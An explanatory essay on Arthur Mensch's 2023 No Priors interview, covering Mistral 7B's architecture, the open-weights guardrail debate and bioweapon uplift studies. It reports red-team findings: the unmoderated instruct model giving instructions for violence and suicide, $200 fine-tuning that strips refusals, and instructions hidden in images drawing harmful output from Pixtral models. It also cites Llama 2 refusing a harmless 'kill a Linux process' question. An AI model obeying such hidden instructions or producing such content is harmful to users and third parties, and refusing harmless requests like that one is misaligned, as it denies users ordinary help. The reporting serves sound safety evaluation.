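# Arthur Mensch on No Priors (November 2023): Mistral 7B and the case for open-weight AI

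## The interview and the model behind it

*Mistral 7B and the Open Source Revolution With Arthur Mensch* is a 33-minute episode of No Priors, a podcast about artificial intelligence. Its hosts, the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, published it on 9 November 2023. Arthur Mensch is the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that was then about six months old. Mistral had released its first large language model, Mistral 7B, with open weights on 27 September 2023. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, and run or alter the model on their own machines.

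Mensch and the podcast's hosts usually call this "open source". "Open weights" is more precise, because a developer can publish the parameters while keeping the training data and training code private, as Mistral did.

The published notes divide the conversation into ten chapters:

| Start | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Why he co-founded Mistral | 4:22 |
| 4:22 | Chinchilla and Proportionality | 1:54 |
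| 6:16 | Mistral 7b | 3:01 |
| 9:17 | Data and Annotations | 1:16 |
| 10:33 | Open Source Ecosystem | 7:03 |
| 17:36 | Proposed Compute and Scale Limits | 2:22 |
| 19:58 | Threat of Bioweapons | 3:10 |
| 23:08 | Guardrails and Safety | 6:38 |
| 29:46 | Mistral Platform | 1:45 |
| 31:31 | French and European AI Startups | to the end |

About 12 of the interview's 33 minutes are on compute limits, bioweapons and guardrails, four times the length of the chapter on the model itself. That is a lot of policy for a product interview, but less surprising a week after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

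No transcript of the episode appears to be public. The written record is a description, chapter times and a few links, which show the topics but not what Mensch said about them. His arguments here and below therefore come from other interviews and statements, mostly from the same months, with the occasion given for each.

### From DeepMind to Mistral

Mensch came to language models from applied mathematics. After studying at École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, he wrote a thesis on machine learning for brain imaging at Inria, the French national computing institute, then spent two years as a postdoc at the École Normale Supérieure. He joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2020. The episode notes link two papers from his time there. The first, known as Retro, describes a model that looks up passages in a large text database while it predicts. The second, known as Chinchilla, is about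 how to use a given amount of training compute and has its own chapter in the interview.

He left in 2023 to found Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Lample had led the development of Meta's Llama models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023), which dates the founding to May. Mistral raised its seed round almost immediately. VentureBeat put the round at $118 million, reportedly the largest in European history, while Crouse, in *Mistral AI Releases Generative AI Model Competitor to Meta’s Llama 2*, gave $113 million and dated it to June. The podcast's description gives "$100M+".

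Mensch described the build to Gil the following year in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, a public conversation at the software company Figma. He said that going from founding to launch took about four months, and that the team started with no GPUs, the chips used for training, and ended up training on "like 500". (*Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI's launch-day statement, describes three months of intense work.) Mensch told Gil that they built a small model first because developers were already building on Meta's Llama 7B, but it wasn't good enough, and his team thought they could make a much better model of the same size.

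### Chinchilla and the cost of running a model

Developers train a language model by feeding it text and adjusting its parameters so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The compute required depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four more to work out the adjustments, so total training compute is C ≈ 6ND, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of training tokens.

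Before 2022 most laboratories spent extra compute on size. They were following a 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended that a tenfold budget go into a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with Mensch as one of the equal first authors, reopened the question. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in several ways. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the prediction error formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best model for that budget. They also fitted a formula to the final error of all their runs:

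L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the condition αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ, which means that at the best split, one per cent more parameters helps exactly as much as one per cent more text. The fitted α and β are fairly close, so parameters and text should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and be trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

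Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan to the schedule on which developers shrink the adjustments to a model during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all their models and measured errors partway through, before the adjustments had shrunk. This made training on less data look worse than it was and skewed the estimate towards larger models.

The estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model of 10 billion parameters, for example, would need 205 billion tokens. The large models of the day were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. So the team used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a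 set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The paper concedes that this is a single comparison at full scale, but its main result has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other teams who also found that data and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate. The figure of 20 is less certain. One of those teams found that the best ratio of data to parameters falls with higher-quality data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the figure as an empirical calibration rather than a direct result of the fitted formula.

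All of this addresses only which model is best for a given training budget. A company that sells access to a model also needs compute to run it. Each token the model reads or writes takes roughly 2N operations, so processing T tokens takes 2NT, compared with 6ND for training. Running the model has therefore used more compute than training it once customers have put more than three times as many tokens through it as it saw in training (T > 3D), whatever the model's size.

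For a product with many users, a company therefore saves money by choosing a smaller N and training on more text to make up the lost quality. It pays for the extra training once and saves on every token afterwards. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls the resulting models inference-optimal, where inference means running a finished model. The strategy has a limit, because more data shrinks the third term of the formula but not the second, A/Nᵅ.

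*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the model's technical paper, which Mensch co-wrote, gives no token count, so it doesn't show how far past 20 tokens per parameter Mistral went. The model has 7.3 billion parameters, so the Chinchilla ratio would call for about 146 billion tokens and 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If each of Mensch's 500 GPUs managed 150 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for data-centre chips in 2023, that run would have taken about one day. A company that had just raised more than $100 million and rented a cluster very probably trained for much longer. In their conclusion, Jiang and colleagues criticise the field for relating capability to training cost alone, when "the problem is rather 3 dimensional" and the missing dimension is the cost of inference. This is consistent with the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which Mensch also co-wrote and which had already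 listed cheaper inference among the benefits of smaller models, though Mistral gave that benefit more weight.

### How Mistral 7B saves memory

Training a small model for longer reduces the computation needed per token. Mistral's engineers also worked to reduce memory use, which often limits how many people one GPU can serve.

Mistral 7B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 32 stacked layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The more closely the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value goes into the result. The layer does this in parallel in 32 "heads", each working with lists of 128 numbers.

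A model generates one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the conversation, and every user needs a separate one.

Grouped-query attention makes each entry in the cache smaller. In the older arrangement all 32 heads have their own keys and values. In Mistral 7B there are still 32 sets of queries, but groups of four share one set of keys and values, so the cache holds 8 sets instead of 32. At 2 bytes per number, one token then takes up

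2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB. With 32 sets it would be 512 KiB. For a conversation of 8,192 tokens the cache comes to 1 GiB instead of 4.

Mistral 7B uses sliding-window attention, which limits how many earlier tokens the model compares with each token. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Each layer of Mistral 7B looks back only 4,096 tokens, so the work grows in proportion to the length. Older text can still have an effect because tokens inside the window carry information from earlier tokens, picked up in the layer below. Over 32 layers, information can in theory travel at most 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000 tokens, though the model may not remember a detail from that far back. Mistral AI's model card lists a context of 8,000 tokens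 for this version, and the company raised it to 32,000 in an update that December.

No layer attends to tokens more than 4,096 positions back, so the cache needs no more than 4,096 slots. Mistral's software writes the entry for position i into slot i mod 4,096, so position 5,000 goes into slot 904 and overwrites what was there. This rolling buffer caps the cache at 0.5 GiB however long the text becomes. That is half of what 8,192 tokens would otherwise need and, as Jiang and colleagues calculate, an eighth of what 32,000 tokens would need. They also measured twice the speed of ordinary attention on texts of 16,000 tokens.

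Together the two changes cut the cache for an 8,192-token conversation from 4 GiB to 0.5 GiB. The parameters occupy about 13.6 GiB at 2 bytes each, which leaves around 10 GiB free on a 24 GiB graphics card of the sort enthusiasts buy for games. Before other overheads, that is enough memory for about twenty such conversations, compared with two without the changes. A hobbyist could run this model at home, and a start-up could serve customers from a single card.

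### What the model could do

Mistral AI published two versions of the model. The base model was trained to predict text, and it continues whatever text a user gives it. Mistral 7B Instruct is the base model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Mistral AI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification (launch announcement, *Mistral 7B*, 2023).

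The obvious rival was Llama 2, Meta's open-weight family, in its versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues ran all the models through their own tests, with results that include the following:

| Model | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Short Python programs (MBPP) | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.8% | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.6% | 35.4% | 34.3% |
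| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 47.5% | 52.2% |

On MMLU, Mistral 7B scored 60.1%, about what Gopher had managed with 38 times as many parameters two years earlier.

Mistral 7B has a large lead in mathematics and programming but almost no lead in trivia. Jiang and colleagues found that it performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning, comprehension and MMLU, but like one only 1.9 times its size on factual knowledge. They attributed the lower figure to its parameter count, which limits how many facts a model can store.

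These results call for some caution because Mistral ran the comparison itself, and the paper describes neither the training data nor any check for test questions that had leaked into it. Hoffmann and colleagues had raised that risk about some of Chinchilla's own scores. Still, an 18-point lead over a model nearly twice the size is hard to attribute to test conditions alone. Small open models had far surpassed these scores by late 2026, and Mistral retired the model in March 2025 in favour of Ministral 3 8B, which is barely larger.

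The instruct model was quicker to make. The team fine-tuned it on public datasets from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and used no proprietary data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers scored out of ten, it reached 6.84, against 6.65 for the chat version of Llama 2 13B. In a blind comparison on a public website, visitors preferred its answers to Llama's 55% of the time, by 5,020 votes to 4,143. Mistral presented the instruct model as a demonstration that anyone could easily fine-tune the base model, and released it without any moderation mechanism.

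## Open weights and who should add the guardrails

Publishing a chat model without moderation fits two views that Mensch defended throughout this period. He thought that developers should share the weights of general models and that the companies building products on those models should decide which outputs to allow.

### The case for sharing weights

One argument is that openness speeds up research. No Priors summarised Mensch's view as open source fuelling "the engine of innovation", and Mistral 7B is a fair example. Its grouped-query attention came from a paper that Joshua Ainslie and colleagues published in May 2023, and Jiang and colleagues thank two outside engineers for helping them adapt freely available attention software. Both examples involve shared methods and code rather than shared weights. Sharing weights lets researchers who could never pay for a training run retrain the finished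 model on new data and publish the results.

Outsiders can also audit an open-weight model. In its launch statement, Mistral AI argued that public institutions and companies could look for flaws themselves and learn to detect misuse. Some models are available only through the provider's API, the connection other software uses to send them requests. Testers then need the provider's permission, and the provider may change the model between tests. A downloaded model stays the same, so a second team can repeat a test exactly.

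Open weights also let customers shrink a model to suit a simple task, or keep confidential data on their own machines. The launch statement describes a "cultural liability" in closed systems, because the provider controls what the model will and won't write for everyone who builds on it.

Mensch's remaining argument is about power. In April 2024 he recalled on 20VC, an investor's podcast, that when he founded Mistral the market had basically one API, soon to be two, and the field looked likely to centralise around a couple of players. A customer who holds the weights can keep using the model if the supplier raises its prices or shuts down.

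Mistral had its own reasons to like these arguments, though that doesn't make them wrong. It was a newcomer with a small budget, and Mensch said in the same interview that distributing models had helped make it a known brand. Mistral's interests were consistent with its principles in 2023, but they would not always be.

### A model is not an application

Mensch's position on guardrails depends on distinguishing the model from the product around it. *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024) republishes a December 2023 conversation between Mensch and Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. In it, Mensch compared a language model to a programming language. He considers both neutral tools that application makers use for good or bad purposes, and he thinks people who want to regulate the model are confusing it with the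 application.

A company that moderates an online forum needs a model that will read and classify racist abuse, while a company that makes a homework helper wants one that avoids it. No single set of refusals suits both, so it makes engineering sense for the developer to supply a capable model and for each application maker to add the controls its own users need. Mensch still took guardrails seriously. He told Gil in March 2024 that controlling what deployed models say, and handling their biases, was the most important problem to work on.

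The analogy between a model and a programming language is weaker than it looks. An instruct model will answer anyone who types a question, whereas a programming language does nothing until somebody writes a program in it. A person who downloads the weights for private use is also both the application maker and the user, so there is nobody else to add the controls.

### The release of September 2023

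Mistral announced its first model by posting a magnet link on Twitter without explanation. A magnet link identifies a file on BitTorrent, a network where users download files from one another's computers. As 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explained, anyone with the link can get the file as long as one person keeps sharing it, and neither Mistral nor a court can delete or amend it. The model's Apache 2.0 licence required only attribution, as The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) noted, whereas Meta's licence for Llama had significant limits.

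Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then compiled a list of 178 questions and the model's answers. 404 Media reviewed the list and ran its own tests, and found that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for suicide and for killing a spouse. Its refusals were inconsistent. For example, it explained how to attack a woman in the street, but recommended a therapist to a user who asked about beating his wife.

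Röttger mainly objected that Mistral had not published a safety evaluation or even mentioned safety, so it had either run no tests or withheld the results. He told 404 Media that if Mistral meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start, particularly because it was offering the model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a key design principle. After he posted his findings, Mistral added a notice to its release page stating that the instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

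This complaint is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on any view about open weights. Even someone who entirely agrees with Mensch that application makers should add the controls will want those makers to know that they need to, and Mistral's notice took only one sentence.

Some of the model's admirers saw its lack of refusals as a benefit. In *Import AI 342*, Jack Clark headed his account "Zero safety attempts", but added that users found the model far more helpful than Llama 2 and that heavy-handed safety training can seem "more like a tax than a benefit". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its weights private. When a16z explained its investment in Mistral that winter, it listed "less restrictive filtering" among the models' strengths.

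### Mistral's technical answer

The October paper's section on guardrails follows Mensch's division of labour. Jiang and colleagues recommend a system prompt, which is text that an application places before every conversation. Theirs has four sentences instructing the model to be careful, respectful and truthful and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With it, the instruct model declined all 175 unsafe prompts it was given.

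That is a good result on a small test. A model that fails on none of 175 questions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1.7% on questions of the same kind, at 95% confidence. A fixed list also doesn't capture how people rephrase their question when their first attempt to get a harmful answer fails.

The team also measured how much the system prompts reduced usefulness. The instruct model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.58 with Mistral's prompt, and to 6.38 with the one Meta wrote for Llama 2. The paper illustrates over-caution with a question about how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. With Meta's prompt, Llama 2 declined on ethical grounds, while Mistral 7B with its own prompt gave the command.

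Jiang and colleagues also used the model as its own moderator, asking it to classify a user's message or its own answer as acceptable or as belonging to one of several categories, such as illegal activity, hateful content and unqualified medical or legal advice. They report a recall of 95.6%, the share of acceptable prompts that the filter let through, and a precision of 99.4%, the share of prompts let through that were acceptable. The test set was balanced between ordinary and adversarial prompts, so out of 100 of each, the filter would wrongly block between four and five ordinary prompts and let through about 0.6 adversarial ones. Mistral's staff picked the prompts by hand, so the figures may not hold for prompts from the public.

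Both tools are useful to a company running a chatbot. The company writes the system prompt and runs the filter on its own servers, and its customers can't switch either off. But neither is part of the weights. Jiang and colleagues describe the system prompt as a way to "optionally enforce" constraints, and someone who has downloaded the model can change it or leave it out. They can also choose not to run a filter.

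### The case against release

Critics of open release point out that it is permanent. When the provider of a closed model discovers a dangerous use, it can retrain the model, add a filter or close the account. Mistral could do none of this for Mistral 7B. The company has since retired the model, but anyone with a copy can still run it. Training a model to refuse certain requests before release only partly helps, because further fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

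If a determined user can strip out trained refusals, then Mensch is right that they are no substitute for controls in the product, and a developer who adds such refusals to an open model gets less protection than the refusal rate suggests. But then nothing Mistral or its customers add later will stop a determined user either, so the decision to publish has to rest on what the model could do without any guardrails. A 7-billion-parameter model in 2023 probably offered little beyond what a search engine did, though 404 Media pointed out that a search engine asked about killing a spouse puts a domestic violence hotline at the top. The question is harder for stronger models, especially when it comes to biological weapons.

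Refusals that stop only casual users still have some value, since most users are casual, but later Mistral models did poorly when tested. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American AI security company, tested two Mistral models that handle images and text, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, with 500 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. According to Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, Enkrypt found them 60 times more prone to produce child sexual exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. Enkrypt attributed the harmful responses to instructions hidden in image files rather than to openly malicious text.

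Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, would study the results, and was partnering on such testing with Thorn, a child-protection organisation. Thorn told Davies it was not then working with Mistral on testing, although the two were in discussions.

Enkrypt sells protection against the problem it reported, and a ratio such as "60 times" means little without the underlying rates, which Davies does not give. Even so, the finding points to a gap in Mensch's argument. He said guardrails should be left to application makers because their needs differ. Their needs do differ on profanity or medical advice, but no legitimate product needs a script for grooming a child, so leaving that refusal to each customer gains nothing. The images with hidden instructions raise a separate problem, because Mistral's moderation service classifies text. It could check a model's written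 answer but not an instruction concealed in a picture. Mistral (2024) had launched the service the previous November, calling "system level guardrails" critical to protecting its customers' products.

Mistral has since moved towards its critics. When it previewed Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it held the weights back for about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral's release announcement describes "built-in guardrails" that separate defensive from malicious cybersecurity work. It reports that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious requests, against 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models. Röttger had asked for this kind of figure three years earlier, though it covers only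 the model as published and not altered copies. Mistral also still makes Mensch's old argument. Franzen reports its pitch that security teams shouldn't depend on closed providers whose filters may refuse legitimate defensive work.

### Mistral as an application maker

Mistral also runs its own chatbot, Le Chat, so it has had to do the job that Mensch assigned to application makers. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports an April 2026 audit of the free version by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The auditors took ten false claims about the war in Iran spread by Russian, Chinese or Iranian state-aligned sources and put each to Le Chat in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to turn it into a post or news story.

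In English, Le Chat repeated the falsehood in 15 of 30 answers. It did so for one of the ten neutral questions, six of the leading ones and eight of the requests for propaganda. In French, it repeated the falsehood in 17 of 30. Mistral did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

The audit used only thirty prompts and tested no other chatbot, so it can't show that Le Chat is worse than its rivals. Le Chat usually gave straight answers to neutral questions. Mensch had also told Gil that the bottleneck for misinformation is spreading it, not writing it. If he was right, Le Chat's compliance with propaganda requests is less serious. But his argument doesn't address the leading questions, where Le Chat confirmed a false belief that the user already held, in one case citing a site from a pro-Kremlin network. Le Chat had found that site on the web, so the fault lay at least partly in the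 product around the model, which is where Mensch wanted the controls to be.

One detail in the audit supports Mensch. The French armed forces ministry told NewsGuard that it was using a customised version of Le Chat with no internet access. Mensch had promised customers this kind of adaptation, and cutting off internet access removes this weakness.

### How much an outsider can audit

Outsiders who have a model's weights can query it without limit and examine its internal workings, but the weights don't reveal what the model was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about building their main model, the model itself and its use. The average was about 41. Stanford University (2025) reported that Mistral's score fell to 18 from 55 the year before, which put it in the bottom group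 with Midjourney and xAI.

Some of that fall comes from the method. The researchers had changed their criteria, and because Mistral didn't submit a report, they compiled one from public information. But they did the same for Anthropic, which lost only 5 points. Mistral scored zero on all twenty training-data items. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy, "We do not communicate on our training datasets", which covers its open models too.

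The model assessed was Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not published, so the score isn't a direct test of its open releases. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which had far more influence, averaged 30. All five had open main models, so publishing weights evidently does not make a company transparent. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, made the same objection to Mistral Large 3 in December, accusing the company of "open-washing" for presenting open weights as open source. Röttger needed no training data for his findings, so Liesenfeld goes too far in saying that proper evaluation is impossible without documented data. But nobody outside Mistral can check whether a model's training data included its test questions, or whose writing it contained.

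### Whether open models won

In September 2023 Mistral AI predicted that open models would "quickly outperform proprietary solutions for most use cases". It also promised to release the strongest open models alongside a commercial line, and within three months it had introduced its first commercial models. By March 2024 Mensch was telling Gil that the closed models were "much stronger". He pointed out that some customers still received the weights and could modify them, though the weights were available only to customers.

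The record since then is mixed. The licences for 2024 come mostly from a wiki page, KidzSearch's *Mistral AI*.

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| May 2024 | Codestral 22B | Weights available, non-production licence |
| November 2024 | Pixtral Large | Weights available, research licence |
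| 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open weights |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Open weights, custom licence announced |

For about two years, Mistral generally gave away its smaller models and sold or restricted its best ones. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by March 2025 Mensch was promising to focus on open source again as a way to beat competitors with more money. Mistral kept that promise with its flagship releases of December 2025 and October 2026.

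Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters and is nearly as good as the best open models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, one point ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Mistral calls it the strongest open model for cyber defence, but it ranks third among open models in the company's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, with 51% against 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

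Closed models were still clearly ahead. Mistral published blind comparisons of models' answers to coding tasks. Graders preferred Large 4 to the open GLM-5.3 64% of the time, but preferred Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, those rates correspond to leads of about 100 and 220 points, so Large 4 trailed Claude by roughly twice as much as it led GLM. After three years, the "quickly outperform" prediction was wrong for demanding work like this. It is more plausible for simpler tasks, where several models are good enough and people can choose on price or privacy, though these comparisons don't test that.

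Mensch's worry about one or two APIs has held up better. Mistral's charts compare Large 4 with open-weight models from at least half a dozen other developers, most of them Chinese, and a customer unhappy with one can download another. But Large 4 needs far more hardware than Mistral 7B, which fitted on a gamer's graphics card. Even the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs, so a bank or a ministry could run it, but most of the hobbyists who downloaded the torrent in 2023 could not.

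## Bioweapons and existential risk: the dispute over evidence

Nobody can withdraw a published model, so Mensch's case for open weights depends on how much harm malicious users could do with the models. He made two claims about this in his March 2024 talk with Gil and complained that the policy debate was merging "very different conversations".

Mensch claimed that there was a lack of evidence that language models help people make biological weapons. He also called existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control, "ill defined" and said there was little scientific evidence for it. He said "a big movement against open source AI" the previous October had forced him to speak up.

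In the same talk he went further and said that generating text is "never an enabler of very harmful behavior". He no longer seems to believe this about computer security, where exploits are a form of text. On 12 May 2026 he testified to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he told the inquiry that models can now orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest exploits, and that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. His claim about bioweapons is narrower, and researchers have been testing it since 2023.

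### Measuring uplift

The claim is about uplift, also called marginal risk, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the internet and other existing tools. Uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the share of people who complete a task with a model and p₀ is the share who complete it without one.

Researchers need a comparison group to find p₀. If 5% of novices with a chatbot finish a difficult laboratory procedure, and 7% of novices with only a search engine also finish it, the 5% is not evidence that the chatbot helped.

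The best-known warning of October 2023 lacked such a group. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The team chose that virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta's own chat version almost always refused, while a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training nearly always tried to help. That fine-tuning cost $200, while training the original had cost Meta about $5 million.

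In the one to three hours allowed, no participant found enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. All but one of the participants found the altered model much more helpful.

Since everyone had both versions of Llama 2, the experiment shows what happens when someone strips out a model's refusals, but not whether either version was better than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that a model saves time and makes a project look feasible, which changes what people attempt, even if the information could be found elsewhere. That is plausible, but a third group with only a web browser would have tested it. They also accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish, and said their warning was about later ones.

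Two studies in early 2024 did include a comparison group. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave small teams up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Those with access scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

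The best controlled studies support Mensch's claim to Gil that evidence was lacking. But OpenAI's study had only about 25 people in each arm of each comparison, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and both studies assessed what people wrote rather than what they could do in a laboratory.

### Stronger models and stronger safeguards

The traditional reason for calm about bioterrorism is that it requires tacit knowledge. Textbooks leave out much of what a virologist learns at the bench, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Boston, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models handle such problems. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, explained the test in a January 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A typical question describes or pictures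 a failed experiment and offers up to about ten explanations. Test-takers get credit only if they pick all the correct ones.

Expert virologists scored 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and teams of experts scored about 40%. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, scored about 45%. These results weaken one of the main reasons for expecting no uplift, although the test doesn't measure uplift either, because it tests a model on its own.

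In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse than before. In the company's own small trial, novices who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a bioweapon had scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies called these decisions precautionary. They had not established that their models would enable a novice to cause a biological disaster, but they no longer felt able to rule it out.

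### What the 2026 trials found

The best evidence for Mensch's position comes from the largest laboratory trial so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. The tasks, which used a harmless virus, represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

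| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row was the main outcome measure, which the team had specified in advance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

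That row counts only nine successful people, though, four with models and five without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, and calculated afterwards that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their other results lean towards a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the model group got through. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

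A second trial that month produced contrary evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems they solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison with experts is skewed in the novices' favor because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two novice groups.

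Both teams used models from around mid-2025, so the difference in their results probably comes from the tasks. A model can supply an answer to someone at a keyboard, but a novice in a laboratory still has to recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand. This barrier may be temporary. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit. An agent that needs less prompting could narrow that gap even if it were no better at answering biology questions.

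Moulange thinks researchers have spent too much effort on novices. Someone with no skill will probably fail even with help, and a top expert doesn't need it, so he expects the largest uplift among people with a doctorate or small, moderately capable groups. He points to Anthropic's trials of its models on biologists with PhDs. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they nearly reached the level that Anthropic had set in advance as critical. This trend is worrying, but it may be less clear than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues describe the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as tests on novices and say that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

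"Lacking evidence" was a fair description in March 2024, but it no longer is. There is good evidence that models help novices with the knowledge part of the work, weaker evidence that they help trained biologists, and very little evidence that they help beginners complete the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and their users keep improving.

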